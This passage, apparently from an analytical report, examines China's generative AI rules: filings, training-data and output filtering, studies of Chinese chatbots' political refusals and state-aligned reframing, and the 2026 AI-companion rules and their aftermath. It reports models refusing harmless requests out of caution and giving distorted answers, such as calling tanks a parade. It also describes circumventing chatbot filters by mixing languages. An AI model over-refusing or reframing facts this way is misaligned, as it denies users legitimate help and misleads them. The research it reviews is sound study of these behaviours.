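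Scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who saw many firms only register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The accounts lawyers gave Bit Wise support Sheehan, at least for companies launching their own public chatbots. Apps that call a model already on the CAC's list only need to register locally.

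The number of filings has grown quickly. Singer and Sheehan count 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. By the end of October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, nearly 500 more than ten months earlier, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and features. Each must display the name of the model it uses and a filing or registration number.

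Singer and Sheehan say that specialised CAC teams audited companies for suitable answers to politically sensitive questions. They take the faster approvals up to 2024 as a sign that officials felt more confident about controlling what models produce. But more filings could also mean more chatbots or a quicker procedure. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to gmt8press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC lists only completed filings, so outsiders cannot work out how many companies gave up.

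### From training data to the user's screen

Companies begin with the training data. Suppose a company samples 1,000 pages from each of two foreign websites. If 30 pages (3%) from an encyclopedia break the rules, the company may use the site after filtering out such pages. If 400 pages (40%) from a news site run by exiles break the rules, the company may not use any of the site, even pages that follow the rules, such as football results. The company samples the data again after collecting it.

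The 5% limit leaves companies room to use foreign text, which they need to stay competitive. The stricter 2023 draft would have left them less room. Woo reports that companies train on sites such as Wikipedia, which covers the Tiananmen Square massacre. The developers of ChatGLM, a leading Chinese model, have written that companies sometimes filter out sensitive keywords and blacklisted pages.

It is unclear how closely companies follow the data rules. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the data-tracing requirements were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a company could use forbidden data and hide it. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses similar doubt because Chinese firms are rushing to release models. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly argued for looser control of training data and more restrictions on output.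 That would suit developers, since a filter can block an answer without removing knowledge from the model.

The state also supplies approved text. Companies that register on the CAC's website can download an official dataset of 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, so no company could build a competitive model from this dataset alone. It is probably more useful later in training, when a fairly small amount of text can change how a model answers. The Decoder's *China tests Xi Jinping LLM as a politically aligned language model* reports that a research institute under the CAC has also built a model around Xi's philosophy and selected documents.

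Older forms of censorship affect models even if a company filters nothing. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows through six studies that government control of the media, in countries around the world, influences models through their training data. A model trained on a lot of state media may repeat the official view even if no one at the company intended it. A pro-government answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a company acted to comply with Article 4.

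After a model has learned from this data, the company trains it further on how to respond. Workers write or grade sample answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If the question is whether Taiwan is a country, for example, workers would mark down an answer that presents both sides and reward one that gives Beijing's position. Under the standard, companies must train and test these workers, keep separate rules for safety examples, and have a reviewer approve each safety example. A draft of another standard would have required safety examples to make up at least 30% of the total.

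While people use a chatbot, filters check each question with keyword lists and classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Companies can check the answers in the same way. Users can sometimes see this happen. DeepSeek's public chatbot deleted messages on taboo subjects, but Peter Gostev, who works in AI at the British company Moonpig, got it to discuss Tiananmen by mixing languages and swapping words, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Woo reports that when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared. So the model often still has the information, but other software stops it from reaching the user. This is less surprising given that a model can make many political mistakes and still meet the 90% pass mark.

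A model that runs on a phone could bypass the filters on a company's servers, so the standard requires a keyword filter on the phone itself, with a list that updates when the phone goes online. The phone must also keep safety logs that it can upload or export. In September and October 2026 the CAC accepted three phone-based services.

The last layer of control applies to users. The standard requires companies to announce that they will suspend, or otherwise act against, people who repeatedly enter unlawful or unhealthy material. Under Article 14 of the 2023 rules, a company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must warn, suspend or otherwise act against the user, keep the records, and report to the authorities. It must also report illegal content that its own model produces, and retrain the model.

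The rules do not explain when asking a question becomes an illegal activity. Someone who keeps asking about 1989 could lose access under the standard, but whether the company should also report that person depends on how it reads the law. Article 11 requires companies to keep conversations confidential and bans them from "illegally" retaining records that identify users. It offers little protection here because Article 14 requires companies to keep some of those records.

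### Why companies do the censoring, and why they block too much

Article 9 makes a chatbot company responsible as the producer of its chatbot's answers, even if a user worked hard to provoke them. This puts the company in a worse position than the owner of an online forum, who may get into trouble for failing to remove what somebody else wrote.

The state has practical reasons to make companies censor their own chatbots. A popular chatbot produces too many new answers every day for officials to review them as they would a book, and only the company can easily retrain the model. The company also pays for the filters and the staff. Chinese websites were already censoring their own users in this way when King and colleagues studied them.

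Delegating censorship to companies probably also spares officials from publishing a full list of forbidden subjects, which would be embarrassing and soon out of date. Companies have to work out the limits from broad rules and whatever officials tell them. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind ChatGLM, warned investors about the rules as it prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu said the rules made it a gatekeeper against illegal information, and that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant.

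A company that can be penalized for its chatbot's answers has a reason to refuse far more questions than the law requires. Suppose an answer that officials object to costs the company an average of 1,000 yuan in penalties and staff time, while refusing a harmless question costs it 1 yuan in lost goodwill. It receives 10,000 questions on a delicate subject, each with a 1% chance of producing an answer that officials would object to. If the chatbot answers them all, about 100 answers cause trouble, costing the company 100,000 yuan. If it refuses them all, it turns away about 9,900 harmless questions and the company loses only 9,900 yuan, so the company has it refuse. With these costs, refusing is cheaper whenever the risk exceeds about 0.1%. Vague bans make this worse, because a company that cannot tell what harms the nation's image will see some risk in almost any question about China.

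Companies may worry more about getting the CAC to accept their next model than about any fine, because they can't predict how it will treat a mistake. The penalties in the 2023 rules look too mild to explain how cautious companies are. Where other laws set no punishment, regulators start with a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the problem. They can suspend a service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

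Enforcement also focuses on prohibited content that filters fail to block. In 2025 the authorities reported removing 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content during three months of one campaign. In the first phase of another, they acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million illegal items, according to a July 2026 digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals don't measure political censorship, since such campaigns also cover offences like fraud and missing labels. Still, a company reading them would learn that it is risky to let prohibited content through.

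The limit on refusing harmless questions discourages excessive caution, but it applies to questions that the company chose. Competition also helps a little, because users who keep getting refusals can switch to another chatbot, though any rival operating legally in China has the same reasons to be careful.

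## What Chinese models refuse to answer

The requests that Chinese chatbots refuse are a clue to what the cautious companies behind them think officials fear, and outsiders can measure these refusals by questioning the models. If the rules mainly serve social stability, the models should refuse to help people in China organise but allow most complaints. If officials mainly want to control what people know, the models should also hide or distort facts that would never lead to a protest.

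Refusal here means that a model openly declines a request. Deflection means that it avoids the request without saying no, for example by pointing the user to official channels.

### Refusals and errors

Jennifer Pan, who helped run the censorship studies of 2011 and 2013, has since tested chatbots. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of GPT and Llama). The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

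When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals were excluded.

Pan and Xu also measured how often answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. It was only about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, so the result depends heavily on the Chinese model chosen.

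In one error, a model disputed the question, replying that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another model described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps the online space clean, and omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third said Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Language models also invent biographies by mistake, so the last example is weak evidence of censorship on its own.

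Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than deliberate censorship. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the cause were that Chinese developers had less money or different customers, their models should also do badly on less sensitive political subjects. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 questions about subjects that people in China can discuss openly, or on which the official line is well known.

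ChatGLM refused least of the four models and was the only one based on a version from before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

These results show that Chinese models avoid subjects the state already censors. They can't show whether the state's main aim is preventing unrest or controlling information, because the list of questions mixes protests with dissidents, Taiwan and ethnic minorities.

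### Organising compared with criticising

Liu and colleagues separated these concerns with an experiment on ten models. Four were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four were Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, one from each country, were small open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights, the numbers set during training.

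In each of the 216 political prompts, a citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful concerning one of 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage. The researchers varied three things:

- The place was China, a foreign democracy or a pair of invented towns.
- The user either supported or opposed the government's policy.
- The user wanted either to organise other people, for instance in a petition, strike or boycott, or to research and write something alone.

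The requests for each place differed only in the city names and the word for the government. For example, one request was about Guangzhou and Wuhan, and another was about Lyon and Marseille.

The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models openly refused.

| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
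| About invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Working alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

General caution about politics can't explain the gap of 62 percentage points between China and foreign democracies, since a model that was cautious about all politics would treat Guangzhou and Lyon alike. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities and suggested official channels. A concern for stability would explain the gap, because a strike in Lyon doesn't threaten the Party. But a wish to protect China's image would also explain it, so the gap doesn't favour one motive over the other.

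The difference in refusals between requests about organising and requests about working alone relates more specifically to stability. It was 27 points for political requests and 8 for apolitical ones, such as a charity book drive, so the models were reacting to more than the word "organise".

The best evidence for the stability motive comes from requests that support the government. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise in its favour, compared with 23.6% of requests to help one person write in its favour and 41.7% of requests to help one person criticise it. They therefore refused to help organised supporters more often than lone critics, which fits an aim of preventing crowds better than an aim of silencing opposition. King and colleagues had found that human censors were also indifferent to whether people supported the government.

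Opinion still mattered, though. Opposing the government raised refusals by 15 points on average, and the 42% refusal rate for criticism that organised nobody is hard to explain by stability alone. The models weren't confusing criticism with mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled the solo criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. (The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify requests about organising in China.)

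The 42% is also an average over all three kinds of place, so it understates how often the models refused criticism in China. The published percentages imply that the four Chinese models refused roughly 248 of 288 requests about China. Even if they refused all 144 that involved organising, they must also have refused at least 104 of the other 144, or 72%. Across all places, they refused only 51 requests to write something favourable without organising. Even if all 51 were about China, they must have refused at least 53 of the 72 requests to write criticism there without organising, or 74%.

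The models must also have refused at least 32 of the 72 requests for solo work supporting the Chinese government's policies. Neither fear of crowds nor dislike of criticism explains these refusals. The simplest explanation is that developers made their models avoid almost anything about politics in China, as their incentives would lead one to expect.

For requests about other countries, the same calculation shows that the models refused at least 40% of those about organising and at most 13% of those about working alone. They therefore separated organising from opinion at least as sharply as they did for China, even though the Party had little to lose. This only slightly weakens the case that stability drives the regulation, because the models refused so many requests about China that organising could hardly raise the rate further.

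### Is regulation the cause?

The American models show smaller versions of the same effects. Their totals imply that at least 64 of their 67 refusals were responses to requests to organise something in China. This fits the theory of selective censorship better than the Chinese models' behaviour does, yet no Chinese regulator approves GPT or Claude. Perhaps these models refuse because organising in China could be dangerous for the user. Since a model can refuse such requests without any order from Beijing, the pattern alone doesn't prove that regulation produced it.

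Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models as a group are especially averse to political requests, but the result was inconclusive. They compared 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging an election, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. There are only 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, however, and about a quarter of them give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The difference also disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment that changed only the wording of requests is much better evidence.

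Some of the results also change with language. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising raised the Chinese models' refusals by 29 points, almost the same as in English. But the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank by 42 points, to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often, in 23% of their answers to political requests compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap, but it remains smaller than in English.

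Deflection may suit a Chinese company better than refusal. The national standard limits how many acceptable questions a model may refuse, and a vague answer about lawful channels could pass where an open refusal would not. Liu and colleagues suggest only that deflecting may have fewer drawbacks for developers than refusing outright. Deflection also makes the restriction easier to miss, because a count of open refusals understates how often the models withhold help in Chinese.

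The study's design can't identify the cause of the refusals because Chinese and American models differ in their training data, developers and safety training, as well as in the law that applies to them. Liu and colleagues are left with three possible explanations for why models refuse harmless criticism. Companies may be cautious because the rules are vague, safety training on other subjects may have carried over, or the refusals may come from the training data. Two AI reviewers also did most of the scoring, although they agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 480 responses.

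The models that refused political requests most often were not the ones whose refusals were hardest to bypass.

### Answers that replace refusals

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes some omissions visible. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. R1 gave no answer on 12 of them. On another 72, about 11%, its reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

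The omissions were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and there were none on technology or the environment. DeepSeek also tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. Only civic mobilisation is about organising people, and a government that valued complaints as information would have little reason to suppress talk of accountability, so this result points towards information control. However, the keyword test is crude, because an answer can discuss a subject without using the keywords.

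Chinese models may also be shifting from refusing to answer to promoting the official account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese. They ran 21,708 trials using 200 images, including the photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing in 1989, and questions in both languages. Two AI judges checked separately for refusals and for "state-aligned framing", meaning a response that advances the government's narrative. One response described a column of tanks as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

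Four successive models from Alibaba's Qwen series changed in a striking way.

| Model | Open refusal | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open. But an answer about a parade gives users no reason to look elsewhere, as a refusal would. A standard that penalises both forbidden answers and excessive refusals would encourage this trend, though nobody has shown that this is why Alibaba's models changed.

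The trend across the four models is uncertain because they differ in size, the last has a different architecture, and four points are too few to establish a trend statistically. Judging whether an answer favours the state is also subjective, and three human experts agreed on it much less than on refusals. The Chinese models used state-aligned framing in 12.9% of trials and the others in 4.0%, but the ratio between the groups fell from about 3.2 to 1.6 when the second AI judge did the scoring. The difference was concentrated on sensitive images, which makes a general lack of ability a less likely cause.

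Taiwan is a useful case because the official position concerns sovereignty, and saying who governs the island doesn't help anyone organise. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions in Chinese and English about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided phrases such as "province of China". Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages. The best Chinese model, MiniMax M2, scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English.

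Ko reports that all six Chinese models failed, but so did nine of the other eleven, because a pass required a perfect score in both languages. The scores are more informative than the pass/fail results. Most American models got at least 8 out of 10 in English, while France's Mistral Large 3 got 3. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring himself. Ten questions are enough to show that some Chinese models repeat Beijing's position, but not to rank the models precisely.

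DeepSeek's ordinary chat model passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English, and Ko suspects that its developer deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners. A difference of four questions is weak evidence for that, and MiniMax did better in English. The Chinese questions also used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have affected the answers.

Still, Article 4's provisions on national unity and the nation's image explain the Taiwan answers much better than fear of protest does.

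### Bias without a censor

Waight and colleagues measured how much state media could enter a model's training data from the web. They searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages matching news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

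The team tested whether such text affects a model by further training Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country. Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects and from the same dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter.

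As expected, commercial American models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, after the answers had been translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, but saw no difference on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country, models also tended to favour a government more in its own language when its press was less free.

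The influence could be greater in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority in Xinjiang.

Chinese models probably get some of their pro-government tone from their training data, but that data explains their refusals less well. Training on official news may lead a model to praise the National People's Congress, but it is unlikely to make the model help with a petition in Canada and refuse the same petition in China. That difference looks more like the result of later training or filters.

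### Do the limits travel abroad?

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't require a company to restrict a model's answers to users in Brazil. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and every copy includes any political limits those weights contain.

Some censorship is built into R1's weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found that the model censored political answers even when it ran privately, without DeepSeek's website or filters. The study used about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 answered 97% of them with a stock positive statement about China and openly refused only 3%. The study also found that an existing set of supposedly censored prompts was misleading, because OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of them too. Many of those prompts asked for something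 harmful and merely mentioned China.

This qualifies Woo's report that much of the censorship disappeared when Americans ran Chinese models on their own computers. A company's website can add filters on top of limits already in the model, so removing the filters removes only some of the censorship. How much remains will vary by model.

Censorship also varies with language. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. But Liu and colleagues found that a later Kimi model refused political requests in English. The results are compatible, since a model may answer factual questions about China and still decline to help organise a petition there. NIST, the agency to which CAISI belongs, also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party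 narratives as American models did. Both bodies are part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI, but their findings on DeepSeek broadly agree with the academic studies.

Ko sees the English answers as aimed at foreign opinion. A more mundane explanation is that Chinese companies must train political limits into the model itself to pass the national standard, and a separate version for foreigners would cost money. Some companies may still adapt to their markets. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models portrayed nearly 4,000 political figures and found that Chinese models focused on domestic users differed from those focused on international users. A single campaign to export propaganda would probably have produced more uniform results, though officials may still welcome the models' influence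 abroad.

People who download a model can also change it. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have produced versions of R1 that refuse fewer political questions and keep most of its abilities. But *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cites work in which refusals matching the Party's views survived in "decensored" models.

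Models built from Chinese ones do not always keep the original's censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model that researchers derived from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities.

The limits are most likely to spread through developers who don't know to look for them. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A foreign company that built a travel app on the model could pass that refusal on to its customers, and neither would be likely to guess the reason.

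## Protecting users from deception, addiction and fraud

In 2026 China regulated heavy use of AI companions, such as a student spending five hours a day talking to a chatbot boyfriend. The Party has less at stake in these conversations than in what chatbots tell people about Tiananmen, so censorship explains such rules badly. The rules therefore help to test whether regulators want to protect users for their own sake or use protection as a cover for control.

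If protecting users were a pretext, the rules would probably contain vague protections that nobody enforced, or duties that mainly gave officials information about users. Regulators who really aimed to protect users would sometimes do so at a cost, such as lost business for Chinese firms, even when they gained no control from it.

### The human-like AI rules

The CAC and four other agencies issued the human-like AI rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) traces the rules partly to China's long record of limiting children's gaming and partly to an American case. Chinese policy circles repeatedly cited a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot. China had seen no comparably publicised case of its own, so regulators were responding more to a harm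 they expected than to a domestic scandal.

The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full into Japanese, covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. It exempts customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research tools, as long as they don't involve such interaction. A tutoring bot that drills verbs is therefore exempt, but it may lose that exemption if a pupil also confides in it every night.

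The rules don't define when a conversation becomes emotional. While they were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a test that would be met by any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the result affects its answers, and it has a "structured empathetic style". A customer-service bot that notices a customer is angry about a late parcel and softens its reply would meet the first two. The final rules would probably exempt that bot, because they require the interaction to be continuing.

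Providers may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, or flatter users until they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and end the conversation when asked. (California has a similar reminder, after three hours.)

If a user shows extreme distress, the service must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies when a user is suffering a heavy financial loss, which would include someone being scammed out of their savings.

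The rules are strictest about minors. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. A special mode must let parents receive risk alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules classify vulnerable people too simply and should also take a user's mental condition into account.

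To do all this, a company has to find out who is a child and who is in distress, which means asking for ages and watching what people write. The rules limit what it can do with that information. Users can copy and delete their chats, and the company may not pass them to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. That exception leaves room for requests from the police.

Article 8 also repeats most of the political bans in the 2023 rules, and adds bans on illegal religious activity and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that contradict its own. The article therefore bars a companion from disputing the Party's version of a famine, as well as from encouraging a user to self-harm. Training data must also conform to the core socialist values.

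The CAC could already censor AI companions under the 2023 rules without a rule about emotional dependence, so this list doesn't make the rest of the document a pretext for censorship.

### What regulators changed after the draft

The CAC published a draft of the rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments for about a month. The final version differs from the draft in ways that are relevant to the regulator's motives.

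| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any service that imitates human traits and interacts emotionally with users | Only continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for everyday tools |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and makes the same contact, but no human has to take over |
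| Minors | Companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under age 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings instead of a ban |
| Training models on chats | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| "Major safety hazards" | If a user has one, the provider limits or suspends service and reports to the authorities | If the service has one, the provider limits or suspends it and keeps records |
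| Political content | National security and honour, ethnic unity, illegal religion, rumours | Adds subversion, separatism, historical nihilism and breaches of core socialist values |
| Fines set by the rules | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases; up to 200,000 if a user's life or health suffers |

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, concludes in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that the final version is easier on industry but stricter about children. The change on training data is the clearest concession to industry. Almost all the companies train their models on users' conversations, so Singer and Sheehan had predicted that regulators would soften or remove the clause. It is less clear why regulators dropped the human takeover. It would have been expensive, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly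 appearing in a private conversation could make a crisis worse.

The ban on virtual partners for minors is the best evidence that protecting users is a real aim, because companies lose customers under it and it gives the state no information and no new power over what people say.

The change to the clause on safety hazards is also evidence against the idea that user protection is a cover for surveillance. The draft clause could have required companies to report users to the authorities, whether the users were in danger or seemed dangerous. An agency that mainly wanted to use AI companions for surveillance would have kept that requirement. However, the 2023 rules still require companies to report users' illegal activities.

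The longer political list is only weak evidence against a protective aim, since companies already had to avoid most of that content. The fines are also hard to interpret. The highest, 200,000 yuan, is for harm to life or health, which fits a protective aim, but the amount is trivial for a company like ByteDance. The rules also leave offences covered by other laws to those laws, so the lack of a special fine for political content doesn't mean regulators care about it less.

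### The end of the custom companions

By the day the rules took effect, three of China's most popular chatbots had removed the feature that let people create their own characters. Tencent's Yuanbao did so on 30 June, according to *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026). Maynard points out that the Chinese word for these characters also means "agents". English headlines about companies removing their agents therefore wrongly suggested a retreat from AI that carries out tasks.

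ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced their withdrawals in the first days of July. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao set its withdrawal for 15 July and cited "product function adjustments". On 4 July, Qwen told users that it would disable their characters on 10 July and that they would lose access to past conversations. The new rules, which were not yet in force at the time, require companies to give notice before ending a service but set no minimum notice period.

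The rules didn't require the shutdowns, because adults may still have virtual partners. ByteDance invited Doubao's users to move their characters to Maoxiang, a sister app for such characters. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), internet commentator Liu Dingding says the companies may have wanted to reduce legal risk and stop spending on a feature that earned little.

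The size of the apps probably mattered too. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and to keep virtual partners in it, the company would have had to reliably tell which users were children. It has far fewer people to check in a separate app. Chatbot companies similarly refuse harmless political questions, because removing a whole feature is simpler than judging each case when a mistake could have serious consequences.

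Many users were distraught. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Some deleted the apps in protest or tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from saved chats. Others started a campaign urging users to call the companies and the authorities.

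One woman's experience supports both the regulators and their critics. She told Sixth Tone, in *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), that she had modelled a character on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to it, and it kept her from moving on, which is the harm the rules describe. But losing it hurt her badly, and she would pay to have it back. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should have let users mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

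The reaction is hard to reconcile with the view that the rules are meant to protect social stability. The shutdown gave many strangers a shared grievance and a reason to organise, which they didn't have when they were chatting privately with AI companions. But officials may not have expected the big apps to withdraw the feature.

Some users suspect that the government wants women to have real relationships and more children. The clause on protecting real-life relationships is compatible with that suspicion, but little else supports it. The rules leave adult romance legal and encourage companions for older people. Dong and Wang note that the State Council's August 2025 policy called for faster development of companion apps.

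### Labels, deepfakes and the courts

The rules on deception deal more with whether people can recognise AI than with how they feel about it. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to put a visible label on AI-made text, images, audio and video that could mislead people. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, information stored with the file that viewers don't normally see. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, expects the mandatory standard for these labels to apply to companion services too.

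The labels work best against people who aren't trying hard to deceive. If someone makes a fake video of a famous doctor recommending worthless pills, the visible label warns viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the scammer crops it out, the platform can still find the hidden label and add its own warning. If the scammer films the screen with another phone, the hidden label is lost too, and the platform has to detect the fake from the picture or sound. A scammer who runs a model on a private computer may never add either label.

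Hidden labels could also help the state trace critics. They identify the company that made the content and give each item a number. If a user asks, a company may supply a version without the visible label, but it must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The record could lead the police to a fraudster or to someone who made a satirical video of an official. The possibility of tracing critics is weak evidence that the rule was meant for that, because any system for tracing fraud would need something similar.

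The Supreme People's Court added a different kind of protection on 7 September 2026 by issuing 24 provisions on AI disputes. Sarah Zhao, a lawyer, explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the provisions are a judicial policy document. They create no new law but set out how courts across the country should apply existing laws, such as the Civil Code.

Under the top court's provisions, nobody may make or distribute a recognisable digital copy of a person's face or voice without consent. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a victim can ask for an injunction if waiting would cause serious harm that is hard to repair, for example when someone spreads a fake sexual video. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* adds that relatives can sue over harmful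 imitations of the dead, and that buyers can seek punitive damages when a fraudulent celebrity endorsement deceives them. Shoppers can also sue a business that harms them by using algorithms to charge people different prices without good reason.

Censorship does not easily explain these remedies. The victim decides whether to sue and receives any damages, and officials learn nothing about critics from a dispute over pills or pricing.

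The court was much more cautious about holding AI companies liable. Unless a law provides otherwise, a victim must prove that the company was at fault. The court told judges to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions the company took, and whether it could foresee and control the risk. It chose this standard because heavier liability might discourage innovation while the industry is young.

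If a chatbot falsely tells people that an accountant went to prison for fraud, she can notify the company, which may be liable for the resulting harm if it doesn't act promptly. To hold the company liable for clients she lost before she notified it, she would generally have to show some other fault, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence about its model. A user who deliberately prompted the chatbot to produce the lie could also be liable.

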